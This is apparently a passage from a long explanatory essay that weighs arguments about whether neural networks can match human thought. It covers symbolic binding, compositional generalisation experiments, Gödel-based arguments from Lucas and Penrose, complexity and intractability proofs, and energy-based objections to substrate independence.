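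Recovery doesn't require roles as simple as those in the table. In *Tensor Product “Variable Binding” and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, a set of slides on Smolensky's paper, Penn distinguishes two conditions for recovery. The stricter one, which the roles in the table meet, is that the roles have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The looser one is linear independence, meaning that no role is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose the patient role is (1, 1). "Ann loves Bob" is then the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1), and multiplying by the agent role returns (4, 3), a mixture of Ann and Bob. But multiplying by (1, −1), which gives 1 with the agent role and 0 with the patient role, returns Ann's vector, (1, 2).

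With fixed roles, building the matrix and reading it are both linear maps. If the network also has to compute the roles, binding multiplies two changing quantities, as attention does when it scores one word against another. In either case, the representations of the two sentences come from the same four vectors and the same operation, so a network that can build one can build the other. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that this is not enough. When someone writes "Ann loves Bob", the word "Ann" is physically there and can have effects, whereas Ann's vector, (1, 2), appears nowhere in the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). This matters if an explanation of thought has to mention the parts as causes, but it matters much less to what the network can do, since one multiplication produces Ann's vector whenever a later step needs it.

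A more practical weakness of the scheme is that if we hold two sentences in mind by adding their matrices, we can lose track of who loves whom. "Ann loves Bob" plus "Carl loves Dee" has exactly the same sum as "Ann loves Dee" plus "Carl loves Bob", because both pairs have Ann and Carl as agents and Bob and Dee as patients. Smolensky notes that no choice of vectors for the bindings avoids this problem. The two sentences need further roles to keep them apart, and these make the representation larger.

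### Nesting and compression

To represent "Carl thinks that Ann loves Bob", the matrix for the inner sentence has to fill a role in the outer one. If each filler has n numbers and each role has m, a simple sentence takes n × m numbers, one level of nesting takes n × m × m, and each further level multiplies the size by m again. With 1,000 numbers for a filler and 10 for a role, a sentence with four levels of nesting would take 100 million numbers. A child can follow "The House That Jack Built", which has four levels by the time it reaches the dog that chased the cat.

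In the 1990s Tony Plate proposed holographic reduced representations, which keep the size constant. The method adds up the entries of the outer product along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges, so binding two vectors of n numbers gives another vector of n numbers. In a two-by-two matrix, it adds the top left entry to the bottom right and the top right to the bottom left. "Ann loves Bob", whose matrix has rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), becomes (2, 5), and "Bob loves Ann" becomes (5, 2). The two sentences still get different vectors, but each takes two numbers instead of four.

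Compression makes retrieval inexact. With these roles, a query for the agent of the first sentence returns (2, 5), which is Ann's vector plus (1, 3), a leftover from Bob. The network then needs a clean-up step that compares the result with every known vector. This step picks Ann because the direction of (2, 5) is about 5 degrees from Ann's and 50 from Bob's, but with only two numbers per vector, this success is lucky. In vectors with hundreds of numbers, unrelated items are nearly at right angles to each other, and the leftovers mostly look like random noise. The noise grows with each added binding until the clean-up step picks the wrong item.

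Chris Eliasmith and colleagues used compressed binding of this kind in Spaun, a brain model published in 2012. Spaun has 2.5 million simulated neurons that communicate in pulses. It sees images of digits and symbols and answers by drawing with a simulated arm. The same model does eight tasks, including copying a digit, remembering a list, counting, answering questions about which digit stood where, and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests. Like people, it makes more errors when recalling the middle of a list than either end.

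Spaun is good evidence that a manageable number of neuron-like parts can bind fillers to roles. It is weaker evidence about learning, because its designers decided what most of its parts should compute and then solved for the connections. A sceptic can fairly object that the designers planned for symbols from the start.

### What trained networks do

The question for current AI is whether training finds such solutions by itself. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this with a small artificial language of commands. They trained recurrent networks on "jump" alone and on other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice". The networks then failed on nearly all new combinations with "jump", which would be trivial for a person who knows what "twice" means. Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted this kind of failure.

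In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a very different result. They taught people invented words for coloured circles and for operations such as "repeat three times", then asked them to interpret new combinations. People gave exactly the right sequence of circles about four times in five. A small transformer did about as well after training on a long series of such puzzles, each with its own rules, and it made some of the same kinds of mistakes. The architecture was standard, so the improvement came from training that rewarded combining words the network had only just met. This training produced systematicity but not much productivity, since the same method failed completely on another test whose correct answers were longer than any in the training data.

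Large language models never had this special training, but work from 2025 suggests that something similar happens in them. Yukang Yang and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3 simple patterns of arbitrary words, such as one where the first and third words match, and traced which of its attention calculations produced the answer. Early layers replaced the words with something like variables that recorded only which positions matched, middle layers continued the pattern using these variables, and late layers looked up the word that belonged to the predicted variable. They concluded that the model's abstract reasoning depends on symbolic mechanisms that emerged in training. If so, Newell and Simon may have been partly right that intelligence needs symbols, but wrong to expect that somebody would have to program them in.

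Another experiment from 2025 seems to point the other way. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. The models solved small versions but failed completely on large ones, even when the prompt spelled out the procedure. Critics replied that ten discs take 1,023 moves, and the models had limited space to write them all out. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended people who can't follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" in much the same way. Anyone who accepts this defence for people should at least consider it for models, and check whether the errors go away when a model has more room or can write a program to do the moves.

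These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that networks can't be systematic, though none of them shows that a network's abilities are systematic everywhere. The Llama model got its mechanisms from ordinary training, which also weakens the suspicion that someone always has to build the symbols in.

### Whether "mere implementation" limits capability

If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right that every network that reasons well merely implements a symbol system, the explanation claim would be seriously weakened, because the theory of thought would be about symbols rather than weights. But their view would support the approximation claim, since a network that implements a symbol system can do whatever that system can do, given the same memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that connectionists and their critics agree that networks can implement symbol-processing machines.

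A network that merely implements a program built on explicit rules could still be limited in what it can do, partly because such programs tend to break down in cases their programmers did not foresee. Smolensky warns that these networks might be faster and tolerate hardware faults better, but would be "just as brittle". He wants the network to hold a structured sentence as a pattern of activity and process all of it in parallel, weighing many soft constraints at once. Rules would describe that process only approximately. On this view, the networks most worth having fall between the two sides of the dilemma.

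The other problem is speed. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that operations like matrix multiplication and ReLUs are the right basis for AGI, or artificial general intelligence. He accepted that a recurrent network can in principle run any algorithm, but worried that some might run hopelessly slowly in that form. His example was Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by exploring many continuations. Engineers at DeepMind wrote this search into the game-playing program AlphaZero by hand. Byrnes guessed that a generic recurrent network that had to learn the search would use parallel hardware to imitate a step-by-step computer, then use that imitation to run a parallel algorithm, perhaps a million times more slowly.

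Byrnes thought the brain might need an algorithm that searches through generative models, which predict what we would observe if something were the case. Someone who hears of a purple jar combines a model of purple with a model of a jar, and the two fit together because their predictions agree. The models of "stationary" and "dancing" can't be combined this way because their predictions conflict. Byrnes thought a transformer might learn to imitate this search within the range of its training data, but he expected it to need far more examples to form new concepts, and he thought its fixed number of layers would limit how long it could deliberate.

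Byrnes called his confidence very low. After a discussion with readers, he withdrew the phrase about matrix multiplications and ReLUs as too vague and restated the claim as one about any specific architecture. In a 2023 note, he warned readers not to assume that he still agreed with most of the post. The worry about layers is also much weaker now that models write out intermediate steps and read them back. His proposed remedy, combining a network with other components such as tree search or a memory, would in any case be enough for a capable machine, even though the network would not do everything itself.

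The worry about new concepts has survived in another form. In March 2026 Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that a model whose weights are frozen after training cannot reproduce what years of learning do to a person. He imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a second program while that program teaches itself the video game Breakout over a million steps. Once training ends, the transformer would have to imitate a million weight changes without changing its own weights. It might copy the moves of a beginner or an expert, but he doubts that it could copy the process of learning that turns one into the other. He thinks the argument holds even if the model writes out intermediate steps or is given a giant textbook of an unfamiliar science to read.

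Opinions differ on how hard it is to make AI models learn continually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", while Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it is easier than it seems. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both men work for a company that sells AI models. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post pointed to a method that the company Sakana released that February, in which a second network generates adjustments to a language model's weights almost instantly. Byrnes found the idea cool but didn't think it amounted to the open-ended learning he had in mind.

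The program that learns Breakout in Byrnes's example is a neural network made of linear maps and nonlinearities, and computing the changes to its weights is also mostly matrix multiplication. Byrnes places human learning in the same broad family of algorithms. His 2026 argument is therefore compatible with a brain or machine that runs on linear algebra throughout, as long as its weights keep changing.

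## Mathematical arguments that human thought cannot be captured by a machine

The dispute between symbols and vectors is about what kind of computation thinking is. Other critics use mathematics to argue that thinking is not computation, or that nobody could ever obtain a program that does it. One argument starts from a theorem of logic, another from the physics of systems such as the weather, and a third from the theory of how long computations take. All three challenge the approximation claim, so if they are sound, they show limits on what machines can do, not just on how we should describe what machines do.

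### Gödel's theorem and the mind

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, explicit enough that a machine can check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that for every consistent formal system that can handle simple arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the system cannot prove.

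Gödel's method turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. We can give each symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", and store a formula in the exponents of the prime numbers. The formula "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, or 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A whole proof becomes one enormous number in the same way, so whether a given number codes a proof of a given formula is a question of arithmetic. Gödel used this to construct a formula G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system".

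G amounts to the claim that G has no proof in the system. Suppose the system proves G. It can check any particular proof by arithmetic, so it can also prove that a proof of G exists. That statement is the negation of G, so the system is inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) uses this proof to argue that minds are not machines. His main premise is that every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. Its starting state corresponds to the axioms, its way of operating to the rules, and the statements it can produce as true to the theorems. Suppose someone claims that a particular machine is a complete model of a person's mind. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula G that it cannot produce as true. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that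 G is true, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind. The same reasoning applies to every other machine, and Lucas concludes that minds are essentially different from machines.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't remove the limitation, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable formula. Even a program that keeps adding such formulas forever is still a program, so it also has an unprovable formula.

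In a later retrospective, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he had meant to show that minds are not Turing machines. A Turing machine can do anything a neural network on ordinary hardware can do, so the argument covers networks of any size. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the argument, if successful, would refute both the computational theory of mind and the view that a machine could, even in principle, have the same cognitive abilities as people. Lucas did allow that people might one day make something out of silicon that has a mind, but he would not have counted it as a machine.

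### Whether people can see what the machine cannot

Lucas reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts, but the published replies were more critical. The earliest objection, which Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, concerns the step where the person sees that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a system with ordinary arithmetic can prove that conditional statement itself. By Gödel's second theorem, however, it cannot prove its own consistency. The person therefore outdoes the machine only if the person knows that the machine is consistent.

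Most mathematicians are confident they know that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. It would be far harder to judge the consistency of a machine that modelled everything a person can think, and experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902, when the second volume of Gottlob Frege's work on the foundations of arithmetic was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that his axioms, which had seemed plainly true, led to a contradiction.

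Size is also a problem, because the formula G for a given machine has to include a description of that machine. A person reading one weight per second would need about 32,000 years to finish the description of a network with a trillion weights, and would then have to judge whether the system is consistent.

Another reply is that people may be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem places no limit on a machine that models them. Alan Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) endorses the concern of Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman about arguments that assume human thought is infallible. Lucas answered that human contradictions are like occasional malfunctions. People drop a contradiction when they notice it, whereas in a standard formal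 system one contradiction is enough to prove every statement.

But a machine can also contradict itself without producing every possible statement. A chatbot's processor multiplies correctly, yet the chatbot may still state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, then correct itself when a user objects. Lucas's premise that a machine is a formal system is true of the processor's steps, but his argument also needs the machine's statements about arithmetic to form a consistent system, which doesn't follow from that premise.

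Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that people may not know which machine they are. Suppose that a mathematician is a consistent machine, and that she knows both which machine she is and that it is consistent. She could then prove a formula that, by Gödel's theorem, she cannot prove. At least one of these suppositions must be false, but it could be one about what she knows, so she could still be a machine. Gödel concluded in 1951 only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first, but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

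The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in a paper with almost the same title, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), and doubted that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the matter. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Everyone else can see that it is true, yet nobody would infer that their minds are of a different kind from his. Any sufficiently reflective thinker, human or not, will have some blind spot of this kind.

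Finally, a person makes only finitely many statements in a lifetime, so there is a program that prints exactly those statements in that order. The program is useless for prediction, but its existence means that Gödel's theorem can't separate machines from actual people, who are the ones that matter for questions of capability. The theorem could at most separate machines from an idealised mind with unlimited time and memory.

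### Penrose's version and his physics

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book contains a version meant to avoid the gap about consistency. Suppose that a program F captures all the methods mathematicians rightly trust, and that they know this. Since they trust their methods, they must also trust F combined with the assumption that F captures those methods. They can then see that the Gödel formula of this combined system is true. But F cannot prove that formula even with the added assumption, although F is supposed to capture everything they can see. Penrose concludes that F does not capture all their methods.

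David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming that mathematicians know their own methods are sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, even for a mind that is not a machine, so the result is no evidence that the formal system F fails to capture mathematicians' reasoning.

Penrose accepts that the brain is physical, so he has to deny the physical Church-Turing thesis and find a process in the brain that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics doesn't provide one, because a normal computer can simulate a quantum computer, though sometimes very slowly. Penrose therefore proposed new physics, in which gravity ends quantum superpositions in a way no program can calculate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

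The proposal remains speculative. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions in microtubules would last at most about a ten-trillionth of a second, while neurons take around a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others disputed his figures. In 2020 Sandro Donadi and colleagues failed to detect the faint radiation predicted by the simplest theory of gravity-related quantum collapse, though Penrose does not think his own version predicts it. Some recent experiments suggest that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. Even if quantum effects turn out to explain that role, known quantum effects are computable, so there would still be no experimental support for the noncomputable physics that Penrose's argument requires.

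### The argument from complex systems

A critic can also grant that the brain obeys ordinary physics and argue that nobody can turn the physics into a usable model. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), take this approach. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher known for his work on how scientific databases classify things. They argue as follows:

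1. An artificial general intelligence needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that reproduces the human brain and nervous system.
3. To reproduce a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.

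Landgrebe and Smith conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible, meaning that it will never exist. They say the same of machines with the general abilities of a crow.

The argument depends mostly on how they define a complex system. Their definition draws on a textbook by the physicist Stefan Thurner and colleagues, and contrasts such systems with simple ones, like a single planet orbiting a star. A complex system's parts, and the ways they interact, change over time, as the connections in a brain do. The interactions depend on which parts meet, whereas gravity follows one law for every pair of masses. Several influences act on the same parts at once, and their effect varies with the surroundings, so researchers can't isolate the system to study it. A constant supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. It is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state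 grow quickly. It is also non-ergodic, meaning that it doesn't keep returning to the same range of states in stable proportions, so even a very long record of its past isn't a fair sample of its future.

Landgrebe and Smith's favourite example is conversation. Every conversation is different, and its meaning depends on who is speaking, where, and what they leave unsaid. They argue that nobody can collect a representative sample of conversations, so no network can learn from data how to hold one. They attribute the success of programs at the board game Go to its fixed rules, which most of life lacks. As evidence that the brain is hard to describe mathematically, they note that the standard neuroscience textbook has almost no mathematics in its 1,696 pages.

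### Practical and mathematical impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology can't do it. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion with a positive energy output. (In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from fusion fuel than its lasers delivered to it, but far less than the lasers drew from the grid.) Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. Turing proved, for example, that no program can decide for every program whether that program will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith claim that models of complex systems are mathematically impossible too.

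The computer scientist William Rapaport replied that Landgrebe and Smith's argument shows at most that modelling the brain is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could succeed. Landgrebe and Smith, who compare artificial general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, anticipate this objection. They say the necessary discoveries would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, that nobody has proposed anything of the kind, and that physicists as good as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come.

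Those are good reasons not to expect an exact theory of the brain soon, but they aren't a proof. A perpetual motion machine would violate the conservation of energy, but there is no comparable theorem that complex systems have no adequate models. Whether they do depends on what "adequate" means.

One of their own examples is the n-body problem, which they cite as mathematically impossible to solve analytically. This means that no general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies that attract each other. But engineers can calculate the paths in many small steps, accurately enough to send spacecraft to Saturn. Rapaport similarly argues that a perfect model of the brain may not be necessary for intelligence, and might not even help.

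### Predicting a person and behaving like one

Chaos makes the premise about prediction look stronger than it is. One example is the rule that replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and always stays between 0 and 1. An error in the starting value doubles at each step on average. An error of one in ten billion that doubles each step exceeds 1 after 34 steps, because 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. By about that point, the calculated series is unrelated to the true one. A starting value ten billion times more accurate would delay this only until step 67. Nobody can measure the state of a brain to ten decimal places, let alone twenty, so no model will predict exactly what a person will be saying an hour from now.

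The same rule is predictable in the long run. From nearly every starting value, the series spends a third of its time below 1/4, a third between 1/4 and 3/4, and a third above 3/4. A program that starts with a slight error gets the sequence of values wrong but still gets these proportions right. Similarly, weather models can't forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next October, but they can simulate a realistic October there.

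A machine needs the second kind of success to be capable. Someone learning French has to say things that a French speaker might well say and that make sense in reply, but she does not have to predict what any particular French speaker will say next. The thought experiment about replacing neurons required the same standard. If capability does not require predicting one person's exact course, the argument is wrong to assume that engineers need the kind of predictive model that chaos rules out.

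Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the rule 4x(1 − x) never changes, while people and languages do. A model of stable proportions is useless if the proportions are not stable. This is a better argument than the one from chaos, and a fair warning about systems that train once on old data and never learn again, similar to Byrnes's worry about frozen weights. But a child also hears only a small, unrepresentative sample of conversations, in a language that keeps changing, yet learns to handle new ones. Learning to converse therefore does not require a representative sample of all future conversations. One could reply that the child's brain succeeds because it does something no machine can, but that assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

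It is also unclear why machines would have to copy people at all in order to match them.

The book's predictions about language have not held up well. Its chapter on conversation argues that conversation machines are "doomed to fail". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was which. The judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a particular persona. Five minutes of small talk is a limited test, and passing it doesn't show mastery of human conversation, but a system that cannot generalise to new dialogues would probably not pass.

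Landgrebe and Smith were not persuaded by the progress of language models. In *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, they write that these models merely compute the most likely sequence of symbols from their training texts, and so capture what is frequent and regular. The revised edition they published in 2025 keeps the core argument. Their description of the computation is roughly right, but it leaves open how much a system has to capture to find the likely continuation of a conversation that nobody has had before.

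### Learning human behaviour from examples

Engineers train a language model on examples of human behaviour rather than deriving it from equations for the brain. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that this approach can't produce a human-like mind. Unlike Lucas, they grant that human thought is a form of computation. They even grant that a program of manageable size could produce human-like behaviour, but they claim that nobody can find it in a feasible time.

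They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with things people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any method of learning, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

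Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation from the distribution, coded as a string of n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that people might show in situation s. Random guessing succeeds at a rate of |Bₛ|/|B|. The program therefore only has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which may be very small as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/nᵏ for some fixed k. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, people might show two of them, n is 100, and the margin is 1/n². Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so Dr. Ingenia's program has to reach 25.01%. She may also fail on most attempts, as long as her chance of success stays within the same limit on how fast it shrinks.

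Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this is intractable, although it sounds easy. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For an input of size n = 10, a method that takes n³ steps needs 1,000 steps, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1,024. At size 100, the first needs a million steps and the second needs more than 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps per second would finish the first in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years.

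More exactly, the proof shows that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard. A fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of problems that nobody yet knows how to solve quickly, such as deciding whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given distance. Nearly all experts believe no such methods exist, although nobody has proved it. The intractability result depends on this assumption, which few critics would dispute.

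### How the proof works

The proof relies on the difficulty of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. We are given samples, each consisting of a string x and a single digit y, which is 0 or 1. We are promised that either some short, fast program always gives the right y for each x, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to decide which is the case. A result Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) implies that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different.

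Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. We give M the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour. M returns a program, which we test on fresh samples. We repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect short program exists, M will eventually return one that clearly beats chance. If no short program can beat chance, M cannot return one that does. We can therefore tell from the test results, with high probability, which case we are in. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

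Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that the AI systems engineers can build in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human only until someone tests them critically. They predict that such systems will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that dividing the work wouldn't help, because a tractable way to learn language, perception and reasoning separately and then combine them would be a tractable way to learn all of cognition, which the theorem rules out. They are mainly arguing against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable.

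### The distribution that is not about people

The proof has a gap at the point where M receives the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D has two meanings. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast program could generate. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. If it does, we cannot use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof does not reach a contradiction.

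The proof works if we instead require M to learn from every distribution of this kind, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known this in some form since the 1980s, and Dr. Ingenia did not need a method that learns everything.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would imply that tasks computers can already learn are intractable. The proof does not depend on the behaviours being human, so we could replace them with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that computers have learned to classify well. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. It would also show that it is intractable to learn whether an image is darker or brighter than a medium grey, which is a trivial task.

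The general mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the class it belongs to contains hard cases. Suppose a host has a long list of conditions for a party, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carl comes", and wants to know whether any guest list satisfies them all. This problem is NP-hard in general, but if every condition mentions only two people, a computer can find the answer quickly even for thousands of guests. Human behaviour might be like the hard lists or like the easy ones, and the theorem doesn't show which.

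There are reasons to think human behaviour is not arbitrary. The moves of human chess players obey the rules of chess, and natural images have edges, surfaces and objects. A learning method that suits such regularities has what researchers call a good inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image, and they learn from photographs much more easily than a method without that bias. A child presumably also starts with a helpful bias from evolution, and acquires human-like behaviour within a few years. Nobody knows whether engineers can find an equally good starting point for everything people do, but the theorem gives no reason to think they can't.

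### Attempts to repair the proof

Van Rooij and colleagues can point out that their proof restricts D to what a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes far too little. A fast program can run a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the pattern from examples, and it can also produce nonsense that no person would write.

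Their paper suggests a more interesting reply. They stress that human thought is general, and that people can use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems. With pen and paper, a person can in principle carry out any algorithm. If so, human behaviour includes the outputs of unlearnable algorithms, and D may include the hard distributions after all.

Guerzhoy considers a repair of this kind and finds several obstacles. People have little working memory, so they write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees these steps may have a much easier task. Code for the algorithms people carry out may also already exist, and it could be in the training data. Some human behaviour is certainly unlearnable. If a person encrypts a message with a one-time pad, a secret list of random letters, no learner without the pad could predict the result. But another person couldn't predict it either,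 and nobody would consider that person less intelligent for it. Repairing the proof would require finding a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important for human-like ability. It would also require a precise definition of "human-like", which neither side has.

The success of language models at predicting words does not refute the theorem. A language model chooses among perhaps a hundred thousand possible next words or word fragments, and it matches the human writer's choice far more often than one time in a hundred thousand, so it appears to do better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues would reply that success in simple situations is compatible with intractability, which concerns how the computation required grows as situations become more complex. They are right, but the same point weakens their own predictions. A result about growth does not by itself specify the size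 at which a problem becomes too hard, so it cannot show that the situations people face in ordinary life are beyond that size.

Guerzhoy concludes that whether human behaviour is learnable remains an open question, and that a proof either way would have to draw on facts about human behaviour.

### What each argument would rule out

If Lucas and Penrose were right, no program of any size, not even a perfect emulation of a brain, could match a human mathematician. On Lucas's version of the argument, though, machines might still do everything that doesn't depend on seeing the truth of unprovable formulas, including most paid work.

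The argument from complex systems would put much more of ordinary life beyond machines. They could not hold a proper conversation or deal with the world as well as a crow does, because nobody could build a good enough model of the abilities involved. They could still handle tasks with fixed rules and many narrow commercial uses, which Landgrebe and Smith are enthusiastic about.

If the learning theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out any dependable and feasible way to find a human-like program from examples of what people do. It would not rule out finding one by a lucky guess. It also would not cover an emulation that engineers built by measuring a brain, because their data would include anatomy as well as behaviour.

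Critics of machine intelligence can't simply combine these arguments, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that a program for human-like behaviour exists, which Lucas and Penrose deny.

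## The case that intelligence depends on the body and on what it is made of

Several critics argue from the physics of brains and bodies that a program that does everything human thought does could be impractical to run, even if it exists and engineers find it. Some of their arguments, if sound, would refute substrate independence, the claim that the same ability could run on different materials. Others show only that a machine made of other materials would need more energy, time or engineering to have that ability.

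### Energy and materials

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, Thagard (2022) warns against drawing conclusions about minds from Turing machines. A Turing machine has an endless tape and uses no energy, while real brains and computers run on limited energy and have to finish in time. Thagard argues that real information processing depends on energy and that energy depends on materials, so information processing depends on materials and substrate independence fails in important real cases. By "depends" he means that changes in one thing cause important changes in the other, and he admits that the argument isn't a strict deduction.

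Thagard's biological evidence is that neurons use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. He follows the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who attributes the rapid growth of the human brain about 1.5 million years ago to cooking, because cooked food yields more energy for the same hours of foraging. Faster processing also takes more energy, but an animal that recognises a predator too slowly gets eaten even if its calculation was correct.

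Thagard's evidence from computing includes a 2020 estimate by Terry Stewart and Chris Eliasmith, who led the work on the brain model Spaun. They calculated that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about as much as a nuclear power plant produces. The brain needs about 20 watts, 25 million times less. He contrasts ordinary computers with neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain by running many simple neuron-like units in parallel and sending pulses only when necessary. IBM's TrueNorth chip runs a million such units on 70 milliwatts. At that rate, 86 billion units, one for each neuron in the brain, would draw about 6 kilowatts, although the units are much simpler than neurons.

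But TrueNorth is made of silicon, like the computers it outperforms, so its savings come from how engineers arranged the material. An ordinary computer uses much of its energy to move numbers around. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. *Making BREAD* describes how brains keep most of their connections short and pack them into three dimensions, and chip designers can copy some of that. Thagard's examples therefore support his first premise better than his second.

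Thagard also objects to the thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time. He argues that silicon devices would be too big for the skull, would differ from neurons in their timing, and could not run on glucose. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik artificial heart in 1982, yet decades later such hearts still serve only as temporary replacements. These are good reasons to doubt that the surgery would work, but they don't apply to a program that runs outside the skull on electricity and calculates the signals of all the neurons. Thagard accepts that his argument doesn't make artificial intelligence impossible, and says that only further research can show whether human thought processes can be converted into computations.

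### The power bills of brains and language models

Answering a message with a language model takes less energy than the half-gigawatt estimate might suggest. The brain runs continuously on about 17 watts (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. A brain uses that much in about two minutes. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in 2025, excluding the energy spent on development. A brain uses that much in about 50 seconds. A person who takes ten minutes to write the same answer therefore uses more energy than the machine.

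The comparison depends on what we count. Jamadar and colleagues report that concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%. If we count only this extra energy, 0.6 watt-hours would power about 42 minutes of concentration. Models that work through long tasks on their own also use substantially more energy than a chatbot. Jamadar and colleagues compare the brain with a large computing cluster that draws 2 megawatts, about 120,000 times as much as the brain (they write "up to six orders of magnitude", which would be a million). But a cluster can serve many people at once, so we can't infer much from this ratio about the energy used for one task.

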